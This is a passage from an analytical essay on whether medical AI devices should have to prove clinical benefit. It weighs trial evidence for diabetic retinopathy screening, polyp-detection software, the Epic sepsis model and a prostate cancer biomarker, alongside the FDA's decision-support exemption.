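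The FDA's special controls for this type of device require clinical testing of accuracy under realistic conditions, which is more than the agency requires for most AI devices, but they don't require evidence on follow-up care or vision. Eight years later, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three prospective studies of a newer system in over 1,200 patients, which again compared the software with expert graders.

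### Whether more patients get examined and treated

The ACCESS trial tested whether offering AI eye examinations during diabetes visits increases screening. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. One group had an IDx-DR examination during the visit, while the control group received a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group over six months.

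Everyone in the AI group was already in the clinic and the examination took about ten minutes, which helps explain the 100% result. But convenience is the benefit the software is supposed to offer, so this is a fair test of it. The effect is likely to be smaller in routine care, where staff are busy and patients have not signed up for a study. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) includes figures from Johns Hopkins primary care clinics in 2021, where about 54.5% of patients had an eye examination at clinics with the software and 40.3% at clinics without it. Those clinics were not randomised, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

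In ACCESS, 16 of the 25 people whom the software flagged (64%) saw a specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% of the control group who did so. The two groups are not comparable, because the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, whereas the control group had only learned that they were due for a check. Among everyone randomised, 16 of 81 people in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the control group saw a specialist. The software changed which people saw a specialist without increasing the number who did.

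That change seems to have been useful. A retina specialist reviewed the AI group's photographs and estimated the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. Those figures imply that about ten of the 25 flagged patients had disease. Specialists found no disease in the 18 control patients they examined. If disease was equally common in both groups, about ten people in the control group also had it and were still undiagnosed after six months. These numbers are small, and the FDA had not authorised IDx-DR for patients this young.

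A trial in Rwanda is a better test of follow-up, because everyone in it had a positive result from the software. Half heard the result immediately and half heard it three to five days later, after a human grader had checked the images. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report that 51.5% of those told immediately and 39.6% of those told later went to their appointment, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Across six studies, including ACCESS and the Rwandan trial, they estimated that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rated the evidence low-certainty. Only two of the studies were randomised, and some clinics also sent reminders or phoned patients to book appointments.

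Follow-up can also fail almost completely. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an Indian public health programme in which staff referred 64 people after AI screening. Only nine are known to have gone, five of them to facilities with no eye services. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The researchers reached only 28 of the 64, so a few more may have gone without their knowledge.

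The table applies these rates to 100 people who have retinopathy and would otherwise go unexamined. The calculation assumes that the software has the 87.2% sensitivity measured in the pivotal trial, and that flagged people with retinopathy are as likely to follow up as flagged people without it.

| Follow-up rate taken from | Flagged patients who see a specialist | People with disease who see one | The same, if the software missed nobody |
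|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 64% | 56 | 64 |
| Rwandan trial, immediate result | 51.5% | 45 | 51 |
| Indian programme | 14% | 12 | 14 |

At the Indian attendance rate, perfect software would help two more people reach a specialist, while raising attendance to the Rwandan rate would help 33 more. A regulator that demanded ever better accuracy would be addressing the wrong part of the problem. Even so, the evidence for benefit is fairly good wherever patients can get to a specialist who treats them. None of these trials shows that anyone kept their sight, but researchers can test the uncertain steps with a few hundred patients over six months or a year.

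### Polyp-marking software and its trials

Most bowel cancers begin as polyps, small growths on the bowel lining. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any polyps that look suspicious. The polyps that can turn into cancer are mainly adenomas, and doctors often miss some.

In 2021 the FDA authorised GI Genius, the first device to use machine learning to find possible polyps during a colonoscopy, through De Novo review. The software analyses the live video, draws a green square around anything that might be a polyp and plays a short sound. It doesn't classify the polyp. The doctor decides whether to look more closely and whether to remove it.

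The maker had run a randomised trial in Italy with 700 patients, but the main analysis covered only the 263 who were having a colonoscopy for screening or routine surveillance. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 55.1% of patients examined with the software and 42.0% of those examined without it. With so few patients, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 25 percentage points.

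Researchers have since run many more trials. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) based its advice on a review of 44 of them, with more than 30,000 patients. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) summarises that review and a computer model of patients' outcomes over the next ten years.

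| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found (trials) | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced growth found (trials) | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a non-precancerous polyp found (trials) | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Bowel cancers per 10,000 people in ten years (model) | 82 | 71 |
| Bowel cancer deaths per 10,000 people in ten years (model) | 15 | 13 |

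The first row is the adenoma detection rate, the usual measure of how well a doctor performs colonoscopies and the main outcome in most of these trials. The software doesn't raise this rate in every trial. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial in routine care, it made no significant difference. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 43% of patients without it and 44% with it. But the average increase across all the trials is clear enough that the dispute is mostly about how much it matters.

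### Why more small polyps may not mean fewer cancers

The adenoma detection rate is a good surrogate endpoint by the usual standards. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy. This suggests, but does not prove, that software which raises the rate also prevents cancer.

However, the research behind this link compares doctors with each other. A doctor with a high detection rate probably inspects the bowel slowly, looks behind its folds and removes polyps completely. Each of these habits could prevent cancer, and the detection rate partly reflects them. Software can raise the rate without changing any of these habits. It can mark only what the camera sees, so a dangerous polyp behind a fold the doctor never inspected will stay there.

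The extra polyps are also mostly the less dangerous kind. For every 100 patients, doctors using the software found an adenoma in eight more patients but an advanced growth in only about one more. Advanced growths, which are larger or look more abnormal under a microscope, are the most likely to become cancer. Many small adenomas never become cancer, so removing them can be overdiagnosis, much like treating a harmless breast tumour. Doctors also remove more polyps that are not precancerous. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, cites a 39% increase in the removal of one such type.

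The software may still be useful. Some small adenomas would have become cancers, and the increase in advanced growths, though small, was statistically significant. The model's estimate of 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 people is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the software prevents cancer, because the modellers took the relationship between detection rates and cancer from a study that compared doctors. If removing adenomas found with software prevents fewer cancers than removing those found by careful doctors, the estimate is too high. The panels that used the model rated its evidence on cancers as very low certainty.

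A trial could settle this, but it would need about 98,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000. To detect the fall in deaths, it would need about 550,000 in each group. The smaller trial would be about twice the size of MASAI, so it is possible, but the software would be long out of date by the end. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, researchers hope ACCEPT, a large study already under way, will show whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths.

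### Same evidence, different advice

In March 2025 three expert panels published guidelines on this software, all using the same model. The ESGE weakly recommended the software, a panel convened by the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) weakly recommended against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation.

The ESGE's panel voted 13 to six in favour. Members disagreed mainly about how to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against a more certain burden. People who have adenomas removed usually need further colonoscopies. In the model, 635 more people per 10,000 needed this surveillance over ten years, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The majority thought most well-informed patients would accept this for a chance of avoiding cancer, and the minority thought they would not.

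*Same evidence but different recommendations*, a 2025 editorial, attributes the disagreement partly to who was on the panels. The ESGE panel had only clinicians, the AGA panel had clinicians and specialists in research methods, and the BMJ panel had both groups and patients. Only the BMJ panel advised against routine use, which suggests that including patients may have mattered, but three panels are too few to tell how much.

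The AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the detection rate "an important surrogate outcome" but says the evidence on cancer and deaths is too uncertain for a recommendation. The AGA wants research to focus on patient outcomes, such as cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy, and says doctors should not feel obliged to use the software. A year later, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), which allows the health service to use six detection programs, including GI Genius, while it collects more evidence. NICE allows only research use of software that judges what kind of polyp the doctor has found.

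A regulator that required proof of clinical benefit would face the same decision as these panels. Better statistics on detection would not settle it, since the panels already had 44 trials. The regulator would have to decide whether 11 fewer cancers justify putting 635 more people in surveillance, and whether a model is good enough evidence for that reduction in cancers.

### Do doctors lose skill?

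Anyone relying on linked evidence also assumes that the software leaves the rest of a doctor's work unchanged. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested this assumption in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021. After its introduction, the software was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

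The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors come to rely on the software and look less carefully without it.

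If so, some of the randomised trials may overstate the software's benefit. When a trial uses the same doctors in both groups, the unassisted colonoscopies are done by doctors who have become used to help. In Poland, the detection rate was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, but the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they ever used it.

Something else may also have lowered detection in all the later colonoscopies. Software that usually raises detection by about eight points should have more than made up for a loss of six, yet detection with it was 25.3%, slightly below the original level. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled and that the extra workload could have caused the fall (Science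 Media Centre Spain, 2025).

Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would not change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the software. Their experience makes a slow drift in ability unlikely, but it also makes it harder to believe that the software could so quickly erode skills built over decades. A lapse in attention is more plausible. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same (0.062 before the software was introduced and 0.063 after). Anyone who doubts that finding extra small adenomas prevents cancer should be equally cautious about claiming that missing them does harm.

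A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used GI Genius. They measured skill by the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With GI Genius | After its removal |
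|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors found significantly more with the software, and after adjustment they were no better or worse without it than at the start. Some of them performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the study wasn't randomised. The results make a large, general loss of skill less likely, but a modest one is still possible. A randomised trial could give only some doctors the software for a year, then compare how they all perform without it.

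### When linked evidence can replace an outcome trial

GI Genius had the better evidence if judged only by trial design. Its maker ran a randomised trial in which doctors used the product on real patients, much like the trials called for in the 2019 proposal, while the maker of IDx-DR ran an accuracy study with no control group. But the case that IDx-DR benefits patients is stronger because of the kind of patients in whom it finds additional disease.

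IDx-DR can screen people who weren't getting eye exams. If they resemble other people with diabetes, some will have mild disease and some will be close to losing their sight, and what doctors know about treatment should apply to them. Polyp-detection software is used on people whom a doctor is already examining, so the extra polyps it finds are ones the doctor would have missed, and these tend to be small. Colonoscopy is known to prevent cancer, but that doesn't establish how much more cancer is prevented by removing these extra polyps. The same uncertainty applies to the extra cases found by breast-screening software.

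So linked evidence can reasonably replace an outcome trial if an effective treatment exists for the kind of extra cases the software finds, and if studies in ordinary clinics show that the patients it flags receive that treatment. The maker should also show that the software does not make other care worse, for example by replacing a fuller eye examination. IDx-DR meets the first condition well and the others in part. A regulator could get the missing evidence by requiring studies like ACCESS in adults, which would cost far less than a trial of blindness.

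If the software mainly adds milder cases, a higher detection rate is not enough, even if many trials confirm it. The maker would need to show an effect on an outcome closer to patients' health, such as cancers diagnosed in the years after a colonoscopy. The strength of linked evidence can also vary between uses of the same product. It would be weaker for IDx-DR in a clinic whose patients already see an eye specialist every year. For polyp software, it would be stronger if trials showed that the software helped doctors with poor detection rates find many more large adenomas. A regulator would therefore have to judge the evidence for a specific use in a specific group of patients, and limit the label accordingly.

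## Sepsis warnings and the tools that regulators do not review

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and the sooner they start the better, so software that detects it early could plausibly save many lives. The best-known such program in the United States, the Epic Sepsis Model, spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. A rule requiring device makers to prove clinical benefit would not have applied to it unless the FDA had also classified the model as a device.

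### What a sepsis alert does

Epic Systems makes electronic record software for hospitals. Its sepsis model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it can trigger an alert to staff.

A sepsis alert helps only if it leads someone to examine the patient and start antibiotics sooner than they otherwise would have. Staff who have seen too many false alarms may dismiss a true one, and staff who trust the software too readily may give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

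Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Makers of sepsis tools can therefore make a linked-evidence argument similar to the one for IDx-DR. The argument is again weakest for the extra cases, which here are those that staff have not yet noticed. Sepsis in these patients may be at an early stage, when antibiotics help most, or it may be hidden among other illnesses, where antibiotics may help less.

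### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold the hospital used, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, so the model caught about 840 cases and missed about 1,700. It also flagged roughly 6,100 patients who did not have sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

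Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from other evaluations ranging from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

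Critics of the FDA still use this episode. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that the team behind the 2026 count of outcome trials listed the Epic model among high-profile failures of AI devices. The FDA had never cleared the model, so its failure was not a failure of FDA clearance.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. Epic replaced a fairly simple regression formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' data. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, retrained it on about 250,000 past visits.

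Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
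|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before staff first acted on suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The bottom row covers only the cases the model caught, and counts an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as acting.

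Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 also seems to rely less on signs that staff already suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff had acted, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Dutta and colleagues found a less reassuring result at Mass General Brigham, where they ran version 2 on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, but it did not change when they used the first culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff. Easy cases also raised the overall AUC a lot, since about two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, hardly any of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency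 department, for whom a warning would be most useful, the AUC was 0.75.

In the same study, both the number of sepsis cases and the model's measured accuracy varied with the definition of sepsis. Among the same patients, the definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, the one for public health surveillance gave 3,881 and 0.85, and the one based on Medicare's quality rules gave 2,366 and 0.94. A company asked to prove accuracy could choose the definition that gave its model the highest score, which it could not do if it had to count deaths.

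False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total, but most of the remaining alerts are false.

The 60% sensitivity was also calculated without some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count comes back, so the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these people made up 30% of sepsis cases. The model would have caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there, though staff had probably already recognised many of the excluded patients.

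A more basic problem is that Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. The cases therefore leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who might gain most from a warning. An accuracy study that uses this definition can't show how many of those patients the model would have found. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and they call for research that does.

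### Prompt and late responders

Researchers at Johns Hopkins prospectively studied deaths among patients at hospitals that had begun using another program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert were less likely to die than those whose clinicians responded late. This finding is more relevant to clinical benefit than anything in the Epic studies, but it doesn't show that the alerts saved lives.

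Whether clinicians respond promptly depends partly on the patient. Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients. Of these, 600 have a straightforward infection, and 10% of them die. The other 400 have several illnesses at once, which makes sepsis harder to recognise, and 20% of them die. Suppose also that the speed of the response doesn't affect anyone's survival, but clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the straightforward cases and 40% of the complicated ones.

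| | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward cases | 48 deaths among 480 | 12 deaths among 120 |
| Complicated cases | 32 deaths among 160 | 48 deaths among 240 |
| All patients | 80 deaths among 640 (12.5%) | 60 deaths among 360 (16.7%) |

Prompt responses appear to cut mortality by about four percentage points even though they have no effect. Researchers can adjust for the severity recorded in the chart, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. The bias could also make prompt responses look worse than they are, if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

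Even a perfect adjustment would only estimate the effect of responding quickly to an alert, and many of the clinicians who did so might have acted just as quickly without one. To learn what the alert adds, researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients whose clinicians never received it.

At least one randomised trial, cited by Wong and colleagues, has made this kind of comparison. Yasir Tarabichi of MetroHealth led the 2022 trial, which tested a system that warned both clinicians and pharmacists in an emergency department. The aim was to get antibiotics to patients sooner. Time to antibiotics is a sensible surrogate, like time to treatment in the Houston stroke study, but faster antibiotics count as a benefit only if the right patients receive them.

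A trial to test whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths would be large, but not unreasonably so. The software could score every patient but show staff the alerts for only a randomly chosen half of those it flags. If 5% of flagged patients die without the alert and 4.5% die with it, researchers would need about 28,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model flags a tenth of all patients, the trial would need about 570,000 hospital visits, two and a half times the number in Wong's study. Staff who get alerts for some patients might become more watchful with the rest, so randomising whole hospitals would be better, though it would require more patients.

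Epic's customers could have provided them. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. If those organisations had upgraded in a random order, researchers could at least have learned whether the new version saves more lives than the old one. Comparing a tool with no alert at all is harder once the tool is in use. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

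### The decision-support exemption

The 2016 law that took some health software out of the legal definition of a device was the 21st Century Cures Act. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) sets out four conditions. Software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or monitor, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
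2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

This is reasonable for a program that checks a prescription against a list of known drug interactions, because a doctor can look up the same list. But software that looks for sepsis in patients' records and raises an alarm is one of the FDA guidance's examples of a device. The guidance says such software fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and the fourth because staff in an emergency have no time to check its reasoning.

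So the Epic model spread even though the FDA had not declared sepsis alarms exempt. Timing helped, because the FDA issued draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 but no final version until September 2022, four years after Epic released the model. Hospitals could also add the model to a record system they already had. And Epic could argue that it supplies a score, while each hospital decides whether to turn that score into an alarm.

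Version 2 came out two months after the final guidance, yet it reached 731 hospitals. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, offers a likely reason. It argues that health systems know some of their decision-support software falls under FDA oversight, but that unclear rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue. The guidance isn't legally binding, so the FDA would have to take action against a particular product, and hospitals would object to losing a tool they use every day.

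The FDA has reviewed other sepsis software. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through De Novo review, so later sepsis programs can now use it as a predicate. But Prenosis has to compete with an unreviewed model that comes with the hospital's records system.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software lost the exemption if it recommended a single course of action or supported urgent decisions. The National Law Review reports that many developers thought the guidance made the exemption much narrower than Congress intended.

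The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The consultancy Hardian Health explains the main differences in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance still excludes urgent decisions, but now under the fourth condition instead of the third.

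Lawyers and doctors disagree about how much this matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is not "a fundamental deregulatory shift". In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji says the FDA "significantly relaxed" its oversight. Covington is right about sepsis alarms, which were devices before and still are. Ranji has a better case on longer-range forecasts. The FDA will leave alone a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but will regulate the same program if it predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours.

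That distinction is a problem for the 2019 proposal because long-range forecasts can change treatment just as much as alarms. In the guidance, the FDA also says it does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, if clinicians review the result and use it for planning. A forecast of death in cancer patients, like the one Parikh worked on, might well go unregulated too, and nobody would then have to show the FDA that it was accurate, let alone that it helped anyone.

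### How a benefit rule could push developers out of review

Developers already design their products to qualify for the exemption. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* says that they remove urgent alerts and change what clinicians see to keep their products from being classified as medical devices. It also says, citing a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, that they avoid giving specific probabilities. Reason is a free-market think tank that wants lighter rules, but the incentive it describes is real.

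Cost explains much of this. The Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, estimates that taking the most basic software through 510(k) costs a few hundred thousand dollars, while a complex class III device with clinical trials costs tens of millions. If having to prove benefit raised the cost for ordinary software even part of the way towards the higher figure, companies would have a much stronger reason to stay exempt.

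The maker of a sepsis program that warns a nurse at 3 a.m. might escape review by turning it into a daily summary of abnormal results and possible explanations for the doctor to read on the morning round. The summary might be exempt, but the doctor would learn of the patient's condition several hours later. A rule meant to ensure that software helps patients could therefore lead companies to sell a less helpful product that nobody has tested.

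This is a good argument against raising the standard only for reviewed products, but a weaker one against requiring proof at all. Congress could narrow the exemption so that forecasts that strongly influence treatment count as devices even when they aren't urgent. The FDA could also enforce its existing policy on sepsis alarms. Until it does, a rule requiring proof of benefit would put companies that submit their products for review at a disadvantage to those that don't.

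Medical Economics' *JAMA medicine is flying blind on AI* reports that nearly 90% of US health systems use some form of AI, and that documentation, scheduling and prior authorisation software also often lies outside FDA oversight. States have begun to regulate where the FDA does not, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but an executive order of December 2025 is intended to undo most of their AI laws.

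### Models built in hospitals

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has argued for years that the agency regulates decision support software too strictly. In a 2025 article for the American Enterprise Institute, he wrote that many makers of medical record systems had deliberately limited their software to avoid costly and uncertain regulation. He wanted the FDA to return to an older reading of the Cures Act that would exempt more products. Healthcare Dive notes that Gottlieb is a partner at a venture capital firm and sits on the board of Tempus AI, so he has a financial interest in the industry.

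Gottlieb's 2026 proposal is more moderate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS they support the plan.

A teaching hospital that builds its own model is well placed to test it, because the hospital controls both the software and the response to it. It can see which patients died, change the alert when nurses ignore it, and show the alert on some wards before others. A software company can do little of this without its customers' help. But the hospital would also be judging its own model, so the new rules should at least require it to publish the results, including the bad ones.

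Local training makes it harder to say which models are hospital-built. At Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the model's structure and inputs, while the hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on its own patients. If that work counts as building a model, the special rules for hospital-built models could cover a commercial product used in hundreds of hospitals. Otherwise, Epic would be responsible for versions trained on data it may never have seen.

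### Should hospitals do the testing?

Version 2's results make a clear case for local testing. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. A national study could not have shown which threshold each hospital needed. According to OR Manager (2025), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, advise hospitals to test models on their own patients before use and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

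Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). It also reports that nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy ready-made software and trust the vendor. The Coalition for Health AI planned a network of outside laboratories to do such testing, but dropped the idea. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes worries about intellectual property and complaints that big technology companies would control smaller rivals' access to the market.

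Even a hospital with plenty of money and skill can't test everything on its own. One with 10,000 visits a year, a tenth of them flagged, would need nearly 60 years to collect enough patients for the trial of deaths described above. It could still find out within months how often the alert is right, how many alerts each nurse receives and whether patients get antibiotics sooner. Many hospitals would have to work together to test whether the alert improves survival, and if the model is sold to hundreds of hospitals, the company selling it is the obvious candidate to organise and pay for that work.

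## A prostate cancer algorithm tested like a predictive biomarker

The 2019 proposal would hold algorithms to the standard for predictive biomarkers. Artera, a California company, makes software that analyses prostate biopsies. Researchers have tested one version as that standard implies, by checking whether it identifies the men who benefit from a particular treatment. They found fairly good evidence that it does, without running a new trial. But the FDA authorised a more modest claim, and Artera sells the predictive version through its own laboratory, without FDA review.

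### Which men need hormone therapy?

Men whose prostate cancer has not spread often have radiotherapy. Adding a few months of hormone therapy, which suppresses male hormones, makes distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) less likely. Hormone therapy can also cause hot flushes, sexual problems, loss of muscle and bone, and possibly heart disease. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases, so many of those who add hormone therapy get only the side effects.

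Doctors usually decide by how dangerous the cancer looks, which is a prognostic judgment. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, tried to predict the effect of the treatment instead. They built their model from the records and stored biopsy slides of earlier trials:

1. A neural network learned to recognise patterns in 2.5 million small patches of tissue from four trials. It had no information about what happened to the patients.
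2. Another model combined these patterns with clinical data, such as the pathologist's grade of the tumour. It learned from 2,024 men in two of the trials. In one trial everyone had hormone therapy, and in the other nobody did.
3. The model gave each man a score for how much hormone therapy should help him. The researchers called roughly the top third "positive".
4. They locked the model, so that nobody could adjust it further, and tested it on a fifth trial.

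The treated and untreated men in the training data came from different trials, so the model could have been fitted to other differences between the trials rather than to the effect of hormone therapy. But the researchers tested it on the fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. A model based on those other differences would probably have failed this test.

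### The interaction test

The researchers had usable slides for 1,594 of the 1,974 men in RTOG 9408, with a median follow-up of 14.9 years. The table shows the share who developed distant metastases within 15 years. For comparison, the last two rows show an invented score that is purely prognostic. In those rows, hormone therapy is assumed to cut every man's risk by 40%, roughly its average effect in the trial.

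| | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTOG 9408, marker-positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| RTOG 9408, marker-negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |
| Invented prognostic score, high risk | 14.4% | 8.6% | 5.8 |
| Invented prognostic score, low risk | 7.4% | 4.4% | 3.0 |

In the trial, treatment reduced the 15-year risk of metastasis by 10.5 percentage points in marker-positive men and 0.5 points in marker-negative men, a treatment-by-marker interaction of 10 points. Doctors would have to treat about 10 marker-positive men, or about 200 marker-negative men, to prevent one metastasis in that time.

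The invented score also has an interaction, of 2.8 points, even though the treatment has the same relative effect on everyone, because men at higher risk have more to gain in absolute terms. Researchers therefore often test whether the relative effects differ, which is harder for a marker to pass. In RTOG 9408, hormone therapy cut the rate of metastasis by 66% among marker-positive men and by 8% among marker-negative men. Spratt and colleagues report a P value of 0.01 for the interaction in their preprint, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the relative effects were the same.

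The same figures can be used to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the marker.

| Who has hormone therapy | Men treated per 1,000 | Men with metastases within 15 years per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 98 |
| Marker-positive men only | 341 | 62 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 59 |

If doctors followed the marker, about 660 men in every 1,000 would avoid the side effects of hormone therapy, and about three more would develop metastases. Many patients would probably accept that trade-off. But the estimate for marker-negative men is imprecise, and hormone therapy could plausibly reduce their risk of metastases by as much as 3.7 percentage points. In that case, about 24 more men would develop metastases, and the choice would be much harder. "No benefit" is therefore too strong a description of the result for this group.

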